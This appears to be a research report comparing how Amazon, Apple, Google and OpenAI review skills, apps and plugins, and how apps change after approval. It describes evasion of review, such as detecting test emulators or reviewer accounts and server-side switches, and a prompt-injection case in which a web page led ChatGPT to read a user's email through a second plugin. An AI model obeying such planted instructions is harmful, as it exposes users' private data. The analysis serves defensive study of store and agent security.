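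Amazon retested skills after release and sometimes caught changes. Le and colleagues published three harmless skills, then altered them to ask for personal information without any reason. Amazon removed all three, but only after seven days. The team repeated the test with five skills, each asking for a different kind of data in its first reply, and Amazon removed those within about a week too. Five more skills asked for the same kinds of data but had a plausible use for it, and Amazon did not remove them. Amazon therefore seems to have applied the same test of relevance in its retests as in its original review.

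The team inferred from requests to their back ends that Amazon kept testing a new skill intermittently for only about seven weeks. This estimate is uncertain because Amazon's test requests look like those of ordinary users, so the team had to tell them apart by timing and variety. Skills that made the improper request only at certain times, or only after an unusual series of answers, escaped detection. One stayed in the store for several months until the team withdrew it.

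The number of broken skills is also hard to reconcile with regular retests of the whole catalogue, since a tester only has to open a skill to find that it doesn't work. Lentzsch and colleagues tried 358 skills whose descriptions suggested that they collected personal data, and 113 did not work. In 2021, Edu and colleagues retested 100 skills that Guo's team had found asking for personal information a year earlier. Three were gone from the store, and 72 were still listed but would not run. Amazon may have retested everything when the catalogue was small and stopped as it grew, or it may have retested old skills and left the broken ones listed.

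Amazon was also slow to act on faults that outsiders reported. From August 2020, Edu and colleagues reported 675 skills with inadequate privacy policies to Amazon and to any developers they could contact. For 246 of these, the policy did not account at all for the data the skill requested. Almost a year later, 107 of the 246 were unchanged. The others had improved policies, no longer requested the data or had left the store.

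Under its current rules, Amazon can withdraw a skill by removing it or hiding it. Nobody can use a removed skill. A hidden skill disappears from searches, but people who had already enabled it can keep using it.

Researchers proposed two ways to close the gap. Cheng and colleagues wanted Amazon to re-certify a skill whenever its front end or back end changed, though they conceded that this would delay updates. Le and colleagues preferred to check replies as users heard them, which is possible because every reply passes through Amazon's cloud. Their program identifies questions about personal information and checks for a matching permission. If there is none, it checks whether the skill's description explains the request, and warns the user if it doesn't. The part that checks descriptions was right on 99% of about 90 labelled skills that were not used in training. This kind of check works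 however often the back end changes, but it cannot detect a developer who has a good reason to ask for data and then misuses it.

### What users expected

Most Alexa users in the survey by Cheng and colleagues trusted Amazon to catch inappropriate content and wanted it to reject malicious skills before publication. Respondents could only choose between before and after publication, so their answers don't show that they thought later checks were unnecessary. About 95% wanted Amazon or Google to test every voice app thoroughly.

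Users were in a poor position to check skills themselves. About 42% of the Alexa users enabled skills by voice, so they did not see the store page with its description and privacy policy. Only 11% definitely knew what personal data their skills could collect. Of the 36 Alexa users with young children, a third tested children's skills extensively at least half the time before enabling them.

A skill's store page could mislead users about who had published it. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts under well-known company names and published skills as "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring". Amazon objected only when they tried "Philips".

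Amazon also counted on its customers to report bad skills. Its stated philosophy was to let them decide, through ratings and reviews, which skills were valuable. In the survey, 69% of Alexa users said they would definitely or probably leave a negative review if a skill did something inappropriate. Such reviews might expose a skill that tells a child a crude joke, but users cannot see what happens to their phone number after the conversation ends.

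### Whether Amazon put quantity first

The store's growth fits Cheng and colleagues' suspicion that Amazon was lenient because it wanted a large catalogue. Edu and colleagues counted 84,856 skills in May 2019 and 124,026 in April 2021. Much of this growth took little effort. They found that at least 7% of skills came from services that let people build them from templates, and that five developers had each published more than a thousand. The name "Cat Facts" appeared 171 times in the English-speaking marketplaces. A company that wanted a high count would also have little reason to delete skills that had stopped working.

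Amazon's payments to developers only partly support this view. One developer told Seymour and colleagues about building skills for bounties of T-shirts and socks, which rewarded quantity. But Amazon's main reward scheme paid the developers of the best-performing skills, and so favoured skills that people used. Another developer recalled receiving nearly 30,000 a month from it at its peak and later being lucky to get over a thousand, despite having more users.

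A wish for growth may have made Amazon more tolerant, but it cannot be the only cause, because Google offered similar rewards and reviewed more strictly. No published evidence shows how Amazon weighed growth against the cost of a stricter review.

### Whether the store improved

The best evidence of change over time is the three-year study by Edu and colleagues. They examined skills in the English-speaking marketplaces that requested permissions for personal data, and classified each privacy policy by whether it accounted for all, some or none of that data.

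| | Skills examined | All data covered | Some covered | None covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 838 | 53% | 11% | 36% |
| July 2020 | 1,635 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| April 2021 | 1,849 | 64% | 15% | 21% |

Some of the improvement in 2021 resulted from the researchers' complaints. But new skills improved as well. Of those that appeared between the second and third counts, 64% had complete policies, compared with 52% of those that appeared between the first and second. Most of their developers had received no complaint about these skills, so Amazon's review may have become stricter, or developers may have learned what it required.

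The team also rebuilt SkillExplorer and ran it on about 35,000 skills in the US store. It found 65 that asked for personal information in conversation, down from 100 the year before. Guo and colleagues had not released their original program, so differences between the two versions may explain some of the drop.

These figures cover privacy policies and requests for data, not how often Amazon's reviewers would now approve a skill that broke the rules. Edu and colleagues suggested repeating the 234-skill experiment to find out, but nobody appears to have done so.

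## App review at Apple and Google Play

Reviewers at Apple's App Store and Google Play have an advantage over Amazon's because they can examine the program itself, in the package of files that users will install. Most apps also depend on a server, however, and Apple and Google control that server no better than Amazon controlled a skill's back end. Researchers and criminals have both got apps through review that later behaved differently. The damage has usually been limited, in large part because of the phone's operating system.

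### From submission to the phone

Both stores check who the developer is. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give truthful, current information about themselves and their business. In 2026, Google began extending its checks to developers who distribute Android apps outside its store. New developers may also have to run a trial before release. In Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a solo developer reports that Google Play would not release an app from a personal account until 12 testers had stayed in a trial for 14 days. This requirement slows down anyone creating throwaway accounts in bulk, though a patient criminal can still meet it.

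The developer then uploads the package with a store listing and notes for the reviewer. Apple requires the notes to describe every new feature in specific terms. If the app needs a login, the developer must normally supply a demonstration account, and the server must be running during the review. The reviewer therefore sees how the server responds to one account over a few days.

Both stores use software to examine each app's package. Apple scans each app for malware and uses machine learning to spot copies of other apps and suspicious changes in updates. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and in 2025 it began using its latest generative AI models to help its human reviewers. Because the stores have each app's code, their software can look for functions that testers never trigger.

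People also review apps, though probably only briefly. Apple received about 25,000 submissions a day in 2025. CNBC reported in 2019 that most of Apple's reviewers had a daily quota of 50 to 100 apps, which leaves five to ten minutes for each. Apple has automated more of the work since then, so the quota may have changed.

According to its *App Review* page, Apple reviews all updates as well as all new apps. This is the re-certification that Cheng and colleagues wanted from Amazon, at least for the part of the app installed on the phone. If an app is already in the store, however, Apple won't delay a bug fix over a guideline violation unless the violation raises a legal or safety issue.

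Google keeps checking apps after it has published them, both in the store and on the phone. Play Protect, the scanner built into Android, scans more than 350 billion apps a day, a figure that must count the same app once for each phone it is on. It also scans apps from outside the store. When it finds a harmful app, it can warn the user, disable the app or delete it.

The iPhone relies more on refusing to run code that lacks a valid signature. In one month in 2026, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside the approved stores. Apple can also disable apps that people have already installed. Steve Jobs confirmed this to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2008 and said he hoped never to do it. Removing an app from either store stops new downloads but usually leaves installed copies working.

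### What the official figures leave out

The latest annual figures for the App Store come from Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| App Store, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | over 2 million |
| Updates among those rejected | nearly 800,000 |
| Rejected for privacy violations | over 443,000 |
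| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | over 22,000 |
| Apps removed for changing after review | nearly 59,000 |
| Developer accounts terminated over fraud concerns | 193,000 |

Google reports fewer categories than Apple. It says it stopped more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps from reaching the store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts (Google, 2026). Both numbers were lower than in the previous two years. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives 2.28 million apps and 333,000 accounts for 2023, and 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts for 2024.

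Google says the count fell because its defences discourage criminals from trying. That may be right, but the count would also fall if Google's checks had begun to miss more. Apple and Google count differently, and, as IBTimes UK points out, neither has an outside auditor check its numbers.

The number of bad apps a store rejects does not show how many got through, because that also depends on the share it catches. If a store catches a share *s* of the bad submissions and rejects *C* of them, then *C*(1 − *s*)/*s* got through. Apple's 22,000 rejections for hidden features would mean that about 2,400 such apps got through if its reviewers caught 90% of them, or 66,000 if they caught 25%.

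The 59,000 removals are more informative about review because Apple had approved each app. Apple says they were apps such as puzzles and calculators that developers changed after approval to commit financial fraud. It removed more than twice as many apps for this as it rejected for hidden features. The categories don't match exactly, and some of the removed apps may have entered the store in earlier years. Still, at least 59,000 apps passed review and then changed, since the count includes only those Apple found.

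A rejection also does not always indicate misconduct. Seven of Caddora's 13 App Store rejections between August and November 2026 concerned the names, words and pictures in the listing. One developer's log is a tiny sample, but it resembles Amazon's list of common reasons for failing a skill.

Outsiders can get a rough idea of what review misses by searching the stores. The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit group, looked for apps that use AI to make pictures of people with little or no clothing, which both companies ban. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that the group found 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, with more than 700 million downloads between them. In a second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, the group found such apps by searching the stores for words like "undress", and the search boxes sometimes suggested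 similar terms. The stores could have found these apps without predicting what developers might do later.

### The rules on later change

Both stores publish long lists of forbidden content, including pornography, malware, scams and false medical claims. A smaller group of rules is meant to keep apps from changing after review.

Under guideline 2.5.2, Apple's main rule on changing an app after review, an app must be self-contained in its package and may not download, install or run code that introduces or changes features. Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming, provided the user can see and edit all of the source code. Apple states the purpose explicitly in its rule for Mac apps, which may not download code or resources that significantly change the app "from what we see during the review process".

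Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy is similar. An app from Google Play may update itself only through Google Play and may not download executable code from anywhere else. Google exempts code, such as JavaScript on a web page, that runs in an interpreter (a program that reads and carries out another program's instructions) and reaches Android's functions only indirectly. Interpreted code must still obey Google's other policies, but an app can download it after the review.

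These rules still allow developers to change a great deal. A hotel app, for example, has to fetch its list of hotels from a server, and the developer can change what the server sends without updating the app on the phone.

Many apps also contain web views, browser windows inside the app. A developer can put a whole feature on a web page, show it in a web view and rewrite it the next day. Google forbids apps from loading untrusted pages into a web view with extra access to the app's own functions. A page without that access can do less to the phone, but it can still show the user anything and ask for anything.

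Developers can also use feature switches, shipping code for two versions of a screen and having a server select which one each user gets. Companies do this for good reasons, such as trying a new design on 1% of customers or turning off a feature that crashes. A reviewer sees only the version the server selected for the reviewer. The package contains the code for the other version, but a reviewer can't tell from it when the switch will change or for whom. Someone other than the app's developer may control the switch, because many apps include components written by advertising or analytics companies. Apple holds the developer responsible for these components, and Google's *Malware* policy covers them too.

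Apple bans features that stay hidden during review. On 16 October 2026 it moved this ban into a separate guideline, 2.5.19, aimed at apps that misrepresent themselves to reviewers and change after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that Apple presented the change as a restatement of an existing prohibition. The new wording may help Apple justify removing an app, but it gives reviewers no new way to detect features that can be switched on from a server outside Apple's control.

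Apple's guideline 4.7 also lets an app offer mini apps, chatbots and plug-ins that are written in web languages and aren't in the app's package. Apple doesn't review each item itself, but it holds the app's developer responsible for all of them. The developer must also provide an index with links to each item and ask the user before sharing data with any one of them.

Replit and Vibecode let people create software by describing it in ordinary language, then try it out inside the app. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple held back updates to both in early 2026, citing its ban on code that alters an app's own functionality or that of other apps. According to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*, a compromise emerged in which Replit would open the new software in an external browser. The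 user would get the same program, but it would no longer run inside an app that Apple had approved, which was what Apple objected to.

### Three experiments on the review process

Security researchers tested these defences in the stores' early years, and their experiments still give the clearest picture of what review can miss.

*Jekyll on iOS* (2013) describes an app that changed its behaviour without downloading any new code. Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech planted flaws in an ordinary news reader and submitted it to Apple, which approved it. Once the app was on their own phones, they sent it data that exploited the flaws and made it run pieces of its approved code in a new order. The app then posted tweets, took photos and sent emails and text messages without the user's knowledge. It passed the phone's signature check because Apple had signed all of its code.

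A reviewer could hardly have seen this behaviour, because the sequence of steps that produced it didn't exist until the attack began. Apple's review may also have been cursory, since the team told *MIT Technology Review* that, judging by the app's own records, Apple had run it for only a few seconds. The team withdrew the app within minutes of its release, before anyone from the public installed it. The case shows that a self-contained app can still change its behaviour after review, though a single app can't show how often such a trick would work.

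Google's early review was almost entirely automatic. In February 2012 the company revealed that it was using a scanner called Bouncer, which ran each app on a simulated phone and checked for signs of malware. Google credited it with a 40% fall in downloads of potentially malicious apps between the first and second halves of 2011. To study Bouncer for *Dissecting the Android Bouncer* (2012), Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller submitted apps that reported back on the environment Bouncer ran them in.

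Bouncer ran an app for about five minutes on a simulated phone that the app could distinguish from a real one. A malicious app could therefore behave well until it was running on a real phone. As with the Alexa skills that counted sessions, more tests of the same kind would have helped Google little. Google could instead make the simulation more lifelike, and so harder to recognise, or look for the hidden behaviour in the code.

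In *Execute This!* (2014), Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues measured how common it was for Android apps to load outside code after review. They wrote a program that searches an app for places where it does this, and ran it on 1,632 popular apps from Google Play. Of these, 151 (9.25%) loaded code without properly checking where it came from, as did 16% of the 50 most popular free apps.

Most of these apps were not malicious. Their developers loaded code at run time to share a common framework, add optional features or test changes. But attackers could insert their own code into such apps, and dishonest developers could use the same technique to evade review. A store cannot treat loading code after installation as proof of bad intent if a large minority of legitimate apps do it. The team proposed that Android itself should refuse to run any loaded code that a trusted checker had not approved.

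Both companies made changes, though not always in response to a particular study. An Apple spokesman told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had changed iOS because of the Jekyll paper. Google announced in 2015 that people had begun reviewing apps before publication. It also restricted how Android apps run code. Apps built for Android 10 or later cannot directly run program files stored in their own writable folders, and apps built for Android 14 or later must mark any code they load as read-only. The read-only rule protects an honest app from tampering by outsiders, but it does little to stop a developer who wants to load harmful code. To stop such developers, Google still relies mainly on its policy and on what its scanners can detect.

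### Apps that changed after approval

Criminals can exploit an app's good record. In 2025, according to the Dutch security company ThreatFabric, a document reader on Google Play worked as promised for about six weeks and attracted tens of thousands of downloads. Its developer then released an update that installed Anatsa, a program that steals banking logins and can move money from the victim's account. The campaign lasted about a week in late June. Google had the chance to examine the update but did not stop it in time. Passing its first review had made matters worse by helping the app build an audience.

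In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites, some of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches but could produce sexual deepfakes from photos of real people. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics who analyzed the apps' code, explaining how they worked. On installation, an app sent a server details such as the user's location and language, and the server selected either the innocent or the explicit version to show that user. Clicking one of the network's advertisements before downloading seemed to be one way to get the explicit version.

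The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, reports that AI Forensics traced 444 app records, but not all of the apps were in the stores at the same time. On 11 September 2026, the group found 27 of them on Google Play and 21 in the App Store. Apple removed 19 after WIRED passed on the web addresses involved, and Google had already removed most of those on its store.

Apple said that the apps had followed the rules when it reviewed them and that the developer later replaced the web content they loaded. Bouchaud's account is slightly different: the server chose which version to show each visitor. Re-certification a month later could have found replaced content, but if the server was choosing a version for each visitor, a second reviewer might well have seen the innocent one again. To catch that kind of app, reviewers have to reach it as an ordinary customer would, in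 this case through an advertisement.

Tsai, a Mac software developer, concludes that App Review cannot defend against such tactics and "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". This is fair for content that appears on a server after approval, but it goes too far for features already in the package. A reviewer who reads the code has some chance of finding those, as Apple's 22,000 rejections suggest.

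A store that relies on punishing developers afterwards also has to avoid punishing honest ones. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, recalls that a separate fraud team then handled terminations for dishonesty, and only for real fraud such as manipulated payments or ratings. In posts that Tsai quotes, he writes that App Review has issued these terminations itself since about mid-2026, with no apparent oversight. One termination notice cited no app, version, date or screenshot. Apple's count of 193,000 closed accounts doesn't show how many belonged to honest developers.

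### What the phone prevents

Review at both stores is quick, partly automatic and demonstrably possible to fool. Yet most people can install an unfamiliar app without much fear that it will read their bank messages. Four protections limit what a bad app can do, and they work whether or not the reviewer noticed anything:

- Signed packages. A cryptographic signature lets the phone detect any alteration to the files. An outsider cannot replace an installed app with a doctored update, because the update needs the right signature too.
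- Sandboxes. The operating system gives each app its own storage and keeps it away from the files of other apps.
- Permissions. An app must ask before it uses the camera, location or contacts, and the user can later withdraw consent.
- Remote removal. The company can stop or delete an app on phones that already have it.

Another benefit of signed packages is that they leave evidence. Bouchaud could take apart the deepfake apps because copies of them existed on people's phones, and anyone who doubted the result could examine the same files.

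Apple's conduct suggests that it does not trust its other safeguards to be enough when an app can bypass the operating system's limits. On the Mac, a user can grant an app Full Disk Access, which lets it read files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple intended this access for backup software. In 2026, Apple announced in the developer notices accompanying its *Siri AI is now open to all developers* that it would make the access harder to grant, because some developers were using it in ways that could expose everything on a user's computer. It added that the danger would grow as AI agents became more capable.

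The store, as well as the operating system, protects users from malicious apps. In 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Those apps ran on the same Android, with the same sandbox and permissions, so something about the store must be keeping many of them out, probably identity checks, review and the risk of losing an account. The comparison is loose, because criminals go where entry is easiest and Google doesn't publish a matching count for its own store. Review also supports the permission system, because a busy user is badly placed to judge how much access an app needs. In 2025 Google prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

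The four protections also share a weakness. They limit what an app can reach but do little to control what it does with data the user gives it. A photo editor with permission to read a picture can send it anywhere. The deepfake apps may not have needed to break out of a sandbox, and they harmed the people in the photos, who had not installed anything. Anatsa worked partly by persuading its victims to grant it permissions they should have refused.

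### Which protections an agent's tools inherit

A tool that runs on a developer's server has few of these protections, and written instructions have a different few.

| | Phone app | Tool on a developer's server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed package | Yes, for every version | No; the user never receives the code | Possible for the skill's files, but not for pages it tells the agent to read |
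| Sandbox | Yes, enforced by the phone | The server cannot reach the user's device, but it receives whatever the agent sends | None for the instructions; scripts have one only if the agent's application supplies it |
| Permissions | Yes, for each kind of data | Only where another service limits the account access it grants | Usually those of the agent itself |
| Remote removal | Yes | An application can block the tool, but cannot recover data already sent | Possible for managed copies, but not for copies saved elsewhere |

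Outside researchers could not examine the hotel search's back-end code as Bouchaud examined the deepfake apps, because they have no copy of it. The agent's encrypted connection proves that it has reached the hotel company's server, but not which code is running there. Unlike an app, the server has no direct access to the phone's files, but this does little to protect the user if the agent can read those files and be manipulated into sending them.

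Removal is potentially quicker for a remote tool than for an app. If every request to the tool passes through one company's assistant, that company can block them all at once without having to reach each phone, although someone must first notice the problem.

Phones were designed so that each app asks for permission in its own name, which lets a user share their location with a map and refuse a calculator. A skill made of written instructions normally has no separate identity. Once the agent reads it, the instructions influence a program that may already have access to email, files and a web browser. The closest equivalent on a Mac is an app with Full Disk Access, which Apple has decided to restrict. Applications can limit an agent's tools more tightly, but a folder of text cannot enforce those limits.

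Apple is trying to fit agent tools into its older system. Under a preview it released in autumn 2026, any developer can let Siri AI, its new assistant, carry out actions in an app, such as booking a reservation. Developers can also write skills that teach the assistant to combine several actions. Apple expects to accept these apps in its store from spring 2027. Because the actions belong to a sandboxed app that Apple has reviewed and signed, a hotel search built this way would keep protections that a bare server lacks, but the list of hotels would still come from the hotel company's computers.

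## OpenAI's plugin directory

The tools in OpenAI's directory usually run on servers that outside developers control, so OpenAI has much the same problem that Amazon had with skills. At first, OpenAI froze each tool's definition at publication and reviewed any change to it. Developers could still change the code on their servers, and they complained of waiting weeks or months for approval of small fixes. By November 2026, OpenAI had dropped the freeze on tools. It now scans each server daily, and a new or altered tool can reach users once it passes automated checks, even if nobody at OpenAI has reviewed it.

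### From ChatGPT plugins to one directory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. Each consisted of a web service and a description of how the model should call it. Developers did not know whether each change to a plugin would need approval. In the forum thread *How do plugin updates work, in terms of OpenAI approval?*, one developer assumed that OpenAI would approve every update. Another hoped it would not, because new kinds of plugin needed frequent revision. This developer suggested that OpenAI approve the developer once and look again only if someone reported a problem.

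Security researchers soon found weaknesses, some of which OpenAI could not have removed by approving plugins one at a time. In May 2023 Johann Rehberger put instructions on a web page. When ChatGPT read the page through one plugin, it followed the instructions and used a second plugin to read the user's email. Both plugins worked as their developers intended. Later that year Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner found plugins in the store that asked for login keys to the users' own servers. They treated these requests as openings for abuse and did not claim that the developers were malicious. In March 2024 Salt Security described flaws in how ChatGPT installed plugins and how some plugins handled logins, one of which could have exposed a user's private code on GitHub. OpenAI closed ChatGPT plugins the following month, so those login flaws no longer apply, but plugins today can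 still pass on hostile text as in Rehberger's demonstration.

OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services. It opened a store for them in January 2024 and reviewed them using both software and people. It is now phasing out custom GPTs too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, in October 2026 the company stopped affected business customers from creating new GPTs and recommended plugins instead.

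The present system dates from December 2025, when OpenAI invited developers to submit apps that connected to ChatGPT through MCP (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). From March 2026 developers could also distribute approved apps as plugins for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. In July OpenAI merged the two catalogues. According to Manufact, a vendor of MCP software, OpenAI moved published apps into the new directory automatically, so developers did not need to do anything. An app that OpenAI had approved for chat thus became available to an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

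### What a developer submits

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the current process. To submit the hotel search, a developer first verifies their own or their company's identity, then uploads a ZIP file containing the listing, the server's address and any agent skills. The developer proves control of the server's domain by publishing a code that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI connects to the server, records its tool definitions, and uses software to check them along with the listing and the skills. The developer must fix some of the problems found before continuing, but can leave others for the review team.

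The developer also gives the review team five requests for testing the server that the plugin should handle, with the expected results, and three that it should not carry out, such as asking a hotel search to cancel a flight. The developer records a video of the tests and, if the plugin needs a login, supplies a working account with sample data. If OpenAI approves the plugin, the developer decides when to publish it. OpenAI emails the reasons for a rejection to the developer, who can appeal.

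OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection: reviewers cannot log in, the test requests produce wrong results, the server returns personal data that the privacy policy does not mention, or a tool's labels do not match what it does. The last two are more closely related to security than the faults on Amazon's list, and a reviewer has to look at what the server returns to find them. But OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it does not commit to having a person test every plugin.

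Developers do not have to supply their server's source code, and they write the test requests and provide the account that reviewers use. A dishonest server could therefore recognise a reviewer by the account name, without having to count sessions as the Alexa test skills did. Developers can also see the tests arrive. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* worked out from an app's usage data when reviewers had tried it. Reviewers can get round this by making up their own requests and using other accounts, which is easy with a public hotel search but much harder with a company's payroll system.

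### Rules on descriptions and labels

The model chooses a tool by reading its description, which the user never sees, so developers can use descriptions to promote their plugins. If a hotel search plugin's description included an instruction to use it for every question about travel, it could take requests away from rival plugins. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that disparage other plugins, include instructions to prefer one plugin, or claim a wider use than the plugin's purpose justifies. They also forbid promotional tool names such as "best" and "official". A reviewer can enforce all these rules by reading the text alone.

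OpenAI also requires descriptions to match what the tools do, which is harder to check. A reviewer can compare the description with the replies to test calls, but those replies may not show hidden side effects, which the guidelines also forbid.

OpenAI also bans tools that accept the name of any operation and requires a separate tool for each one, so that reviewers can see what the plugin offers. Otherwise, a developer could register a single tool called "run" and add operations later without changing the definition that reviewers have checked.

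Every tool must also carry three labels, each set to true or false:

- *readOnlyHint* is true if the tool only retrieves or computes something.
- *destructiveHint* is true if the tool may delete, overwrite or do something else that the user cannot reverse.
- *openWorldHint* is true if the tool deals with the public internet or other open-ended destinations, as opposed to one private account or catalogue.

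The hotel search is read-only. A tool that booked a non-refundable room would count as destructive because the user could not get the payment back.

These labels affect what happens during use. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. OpenAI says the labels inform such safeguards but don't replace them. If a developer labelled the booking tool read-only, ChatGPT might spend the user's money without asking.

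In April 2026, OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation required developers to justify each label in detail, and its *Plugins* documentation still had an equivalent requirement on 31 August. OpenAI had dropped the requirement by 23 October. Developers now appeal if the automated review disputes a label.

OpenAI has also changed the definition of its open-world label. In August, its *Submit plugins* applied the label to tools that could change something publicly visible. By October, the label also covered tools that only search the web. A web-search tool labeled correctly in August could therefore have been mislabeled by October, even though its developer had changed nothing.

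### What the lock covered

OpenAI's original rule was that "tool names, signatures, and descriptions are locked for safety" once an app is published, according to a developer who quotes it in the thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. (A signature is the set of inputs a tool accepts.) OpenAI stored the definitions when the developer submitted the app, and ChatGPT used that copy from then on. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez describes changing one tool description after publication and finding that ChatGPT still used the old one, even after a reinstall of the plugin. To update the stored copy, a developer had to submit a new version, wait for the review and publish it.

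In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, an OpenAI staff member explained that every call still went to the developer's live server, so the tools themselves were not locked.

For the hotel search, the lock would have held back for review a new description that told the model to send the traveller's name and home address. A reviewer could then have rejected it for asking for more data than the search needs. But the lock would not have stopped the developer from ranking hotels by commission or copying searches to a data broker, since both changes are made in the server's code. It also would not have stopped a hotel from adding instructions for AI assistants to its own listing.

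The lock even made updates awkward to review. Reviewers had to test the new version on a running server, usually the same one the public was using. One developer in the same thread pointed out that upgrading it for the reviewers would release the new version before they had approved it. OpenAI's employee replied that development teams generally kept their old tools working alongside the new ones for two or three versions. This keeps the app from breaking, but new code in an existing tool can still reach the public before the review is over.

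Developers also got conflicting advice. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, a reply signed "Mark G." told them that even back-end changes needed a new review. This contradicts the explanation from OpenAI's employee, and OpenAI now tells developers they can fix a server without resubmitting if the published definitions still hold. OpenAI would have struggled to enforce the stricter rule because it keeps no copy of the server's code. Conscientious developers who believed the rule may have delayed repairs they could have made immediately.

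OpenAI began to relax the lock by late May 2026. An app can show a widget, a small web page inside the conversation, and OpenAI had been serving widgets from copies stored at submission. OpenAI told developers in *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* that they could now change widgets without another review, and that users would see the new version within hours. Users can therefore see a different widget from the one the reviewer saw, as with web pages inside phone apps. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* describes another relaxation from about the same time. Once an app was approved to embed outside web pages, its new versions no longer had to repeat the special review for that feature.

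### Automatic updates

Until at least 19 August 2026, OpenAI locked tool definitions and required a new submission for any change to them. By 5 November, it had replaced the lock, and OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* stated that the company would pick up changes to developers' servers automatically. OpenAI may have made the change at its developer conference on 29 September, where it announced a redesigned submission process, according to the Chinese reporter 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*. But 杨 does not mention automatic updates, and OpenAI did not list the change in its plugin changelog.

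OpenAI now fetches the tool definitions from each server once a day, or sooner if the developer asks, and compares them with the published ones. It treats each tool separately. Suppose the hotel developer adds a tool that books rooms, adds a field for children's ages to the search, and deletes a tool that offered city guides. The next scan removes the city guides immediately. If the booking tool passes the automated checks but the change to the search does not, users can book rooms but still search with the old fields. The developer can correct the search and request another scan, or appeal to the review team.

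| Change | What OpenAI requires now |
|---|---|
| New tool, or new description, inputs or labels | Automated checks |
| Deleted tool | Nothing; the tool disappears at the next scan |
| Back-end code or the data it returns | Nothing, if the published definition still holds |
| Compatible change to a widget's content | Nothing; users may see the old version for up to an hour |
| Listing or agent skills | A new package and another review |
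| Server moved to a different host | A new plugin and a full review |

OpenAI's reviewers approved a plugin that looked up hotels, and the same listing can now offer a booking tool that spends money. The tool's labels should make ChatGPT ask before it books, provided the developer set them correctly and the user has not turned off such questions. But OpenAI's published process does not require a person to examine the new tool unless the developer appeals.

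A description could also drift far from what the reviewers read through a series of minor-looking changes, because each altered definition that passes is published and becomes the baseline for the next scan. The checks might catch this if they also evaluate each new definition on its own, but OpenAI does not explain them in enough detail to tell.

OpenAI is stricter about changes to a server's address. Kraishan found servers that had changed host while keeping the same name, and OpenAI's directory would have required each of them to go through review as a new plugin. The rule does not help if the developer sells the company or loses control of the domain, because the address stays the same.

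The new rule does not change how back-end updates are handled. OpenAI tells developers, "Server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them." It describes the scan as a comparison of definitions and does not mention calling the tools to check that they still behave as described, so users are left to notice most server changes. OpenAI investigates their reports and can remove a plugin without notice, but a traveller who gets a plausible list of hotels has no reason to report a problem.

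### The cost of waiting for review

Developers' complaints give some idea of the delays the lock caused. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer had waited almost two months for approval of a small interface fix that did not change the tool definitions. Another had waited about two and a half months for a first review, in which OpenAI rejected the app before reversing its decision on appeal. A third got an app approved, found a bug before publishing it, and expected to wait another three months for approval of the corrected version. Developers in the thread about server addresses reported waits of about two weeks. These are individual accounts, mostly from people who were complaining, so they do not show how long a typical review took.

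An OpenAI employee replied that the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle more submissions. The employee said things had improved and asked developers to report any wait of more than a week. OpenAI still gives no estimate of how long a review will take, and it refuses requests to speed one up.

Much of the delay seems to have been unrelated to careful examination. The developer who could tell when reviewers had tested an app received the verdict weeks later. Time in a queue delays users as much as time spent testing, but it does not help reviewers find problems. OpenAI could have shortened the wait by hiring more reviewers, without giving up human review of new definitions.

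The lock delayed a security fix only when the fault was in the definition rather than on the server. If the hotel server showed one guest's bookings to another, its developer could repair the code the same day under either rule. But if the definition included a request for a passport number that the search did not need, the developer could only make the server discard the number. ChatGPT would have kept asking for it and sending it until OpenAI approved a new definition, for two months if approval took that long. Under the present rule, the correction can go live within about a day if it passes the checks, but so can a change that adds such a request if the checks miss it.

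The lock was therefore hardest on honest developers. A dishonest one could leave the definition alone and change the server, which neither rule prevents. The lock still gave some protection. A model is meant to follow the description, whereas model developers try to train it to treat a server's replies as data. An attacker therefore has more to gain from changing the description than from putting instructions in the replies.

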